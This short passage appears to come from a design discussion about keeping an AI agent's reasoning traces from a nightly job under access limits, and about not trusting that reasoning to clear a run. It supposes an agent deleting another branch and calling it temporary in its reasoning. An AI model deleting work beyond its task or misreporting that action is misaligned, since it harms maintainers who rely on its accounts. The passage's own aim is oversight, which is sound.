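For the nightly job, the benefits probably outweigh these drawbacks. The team can store the reasoning with the full trace, under the same access limits and deletion date, and use it to choose which inputs to test. It shouldn't automatically clear a run because the agent's explanation looks innocent. If the agent deletes another branch, a maintainer should investigate even if the agent wrote in its reasoning that the branch was temporary.
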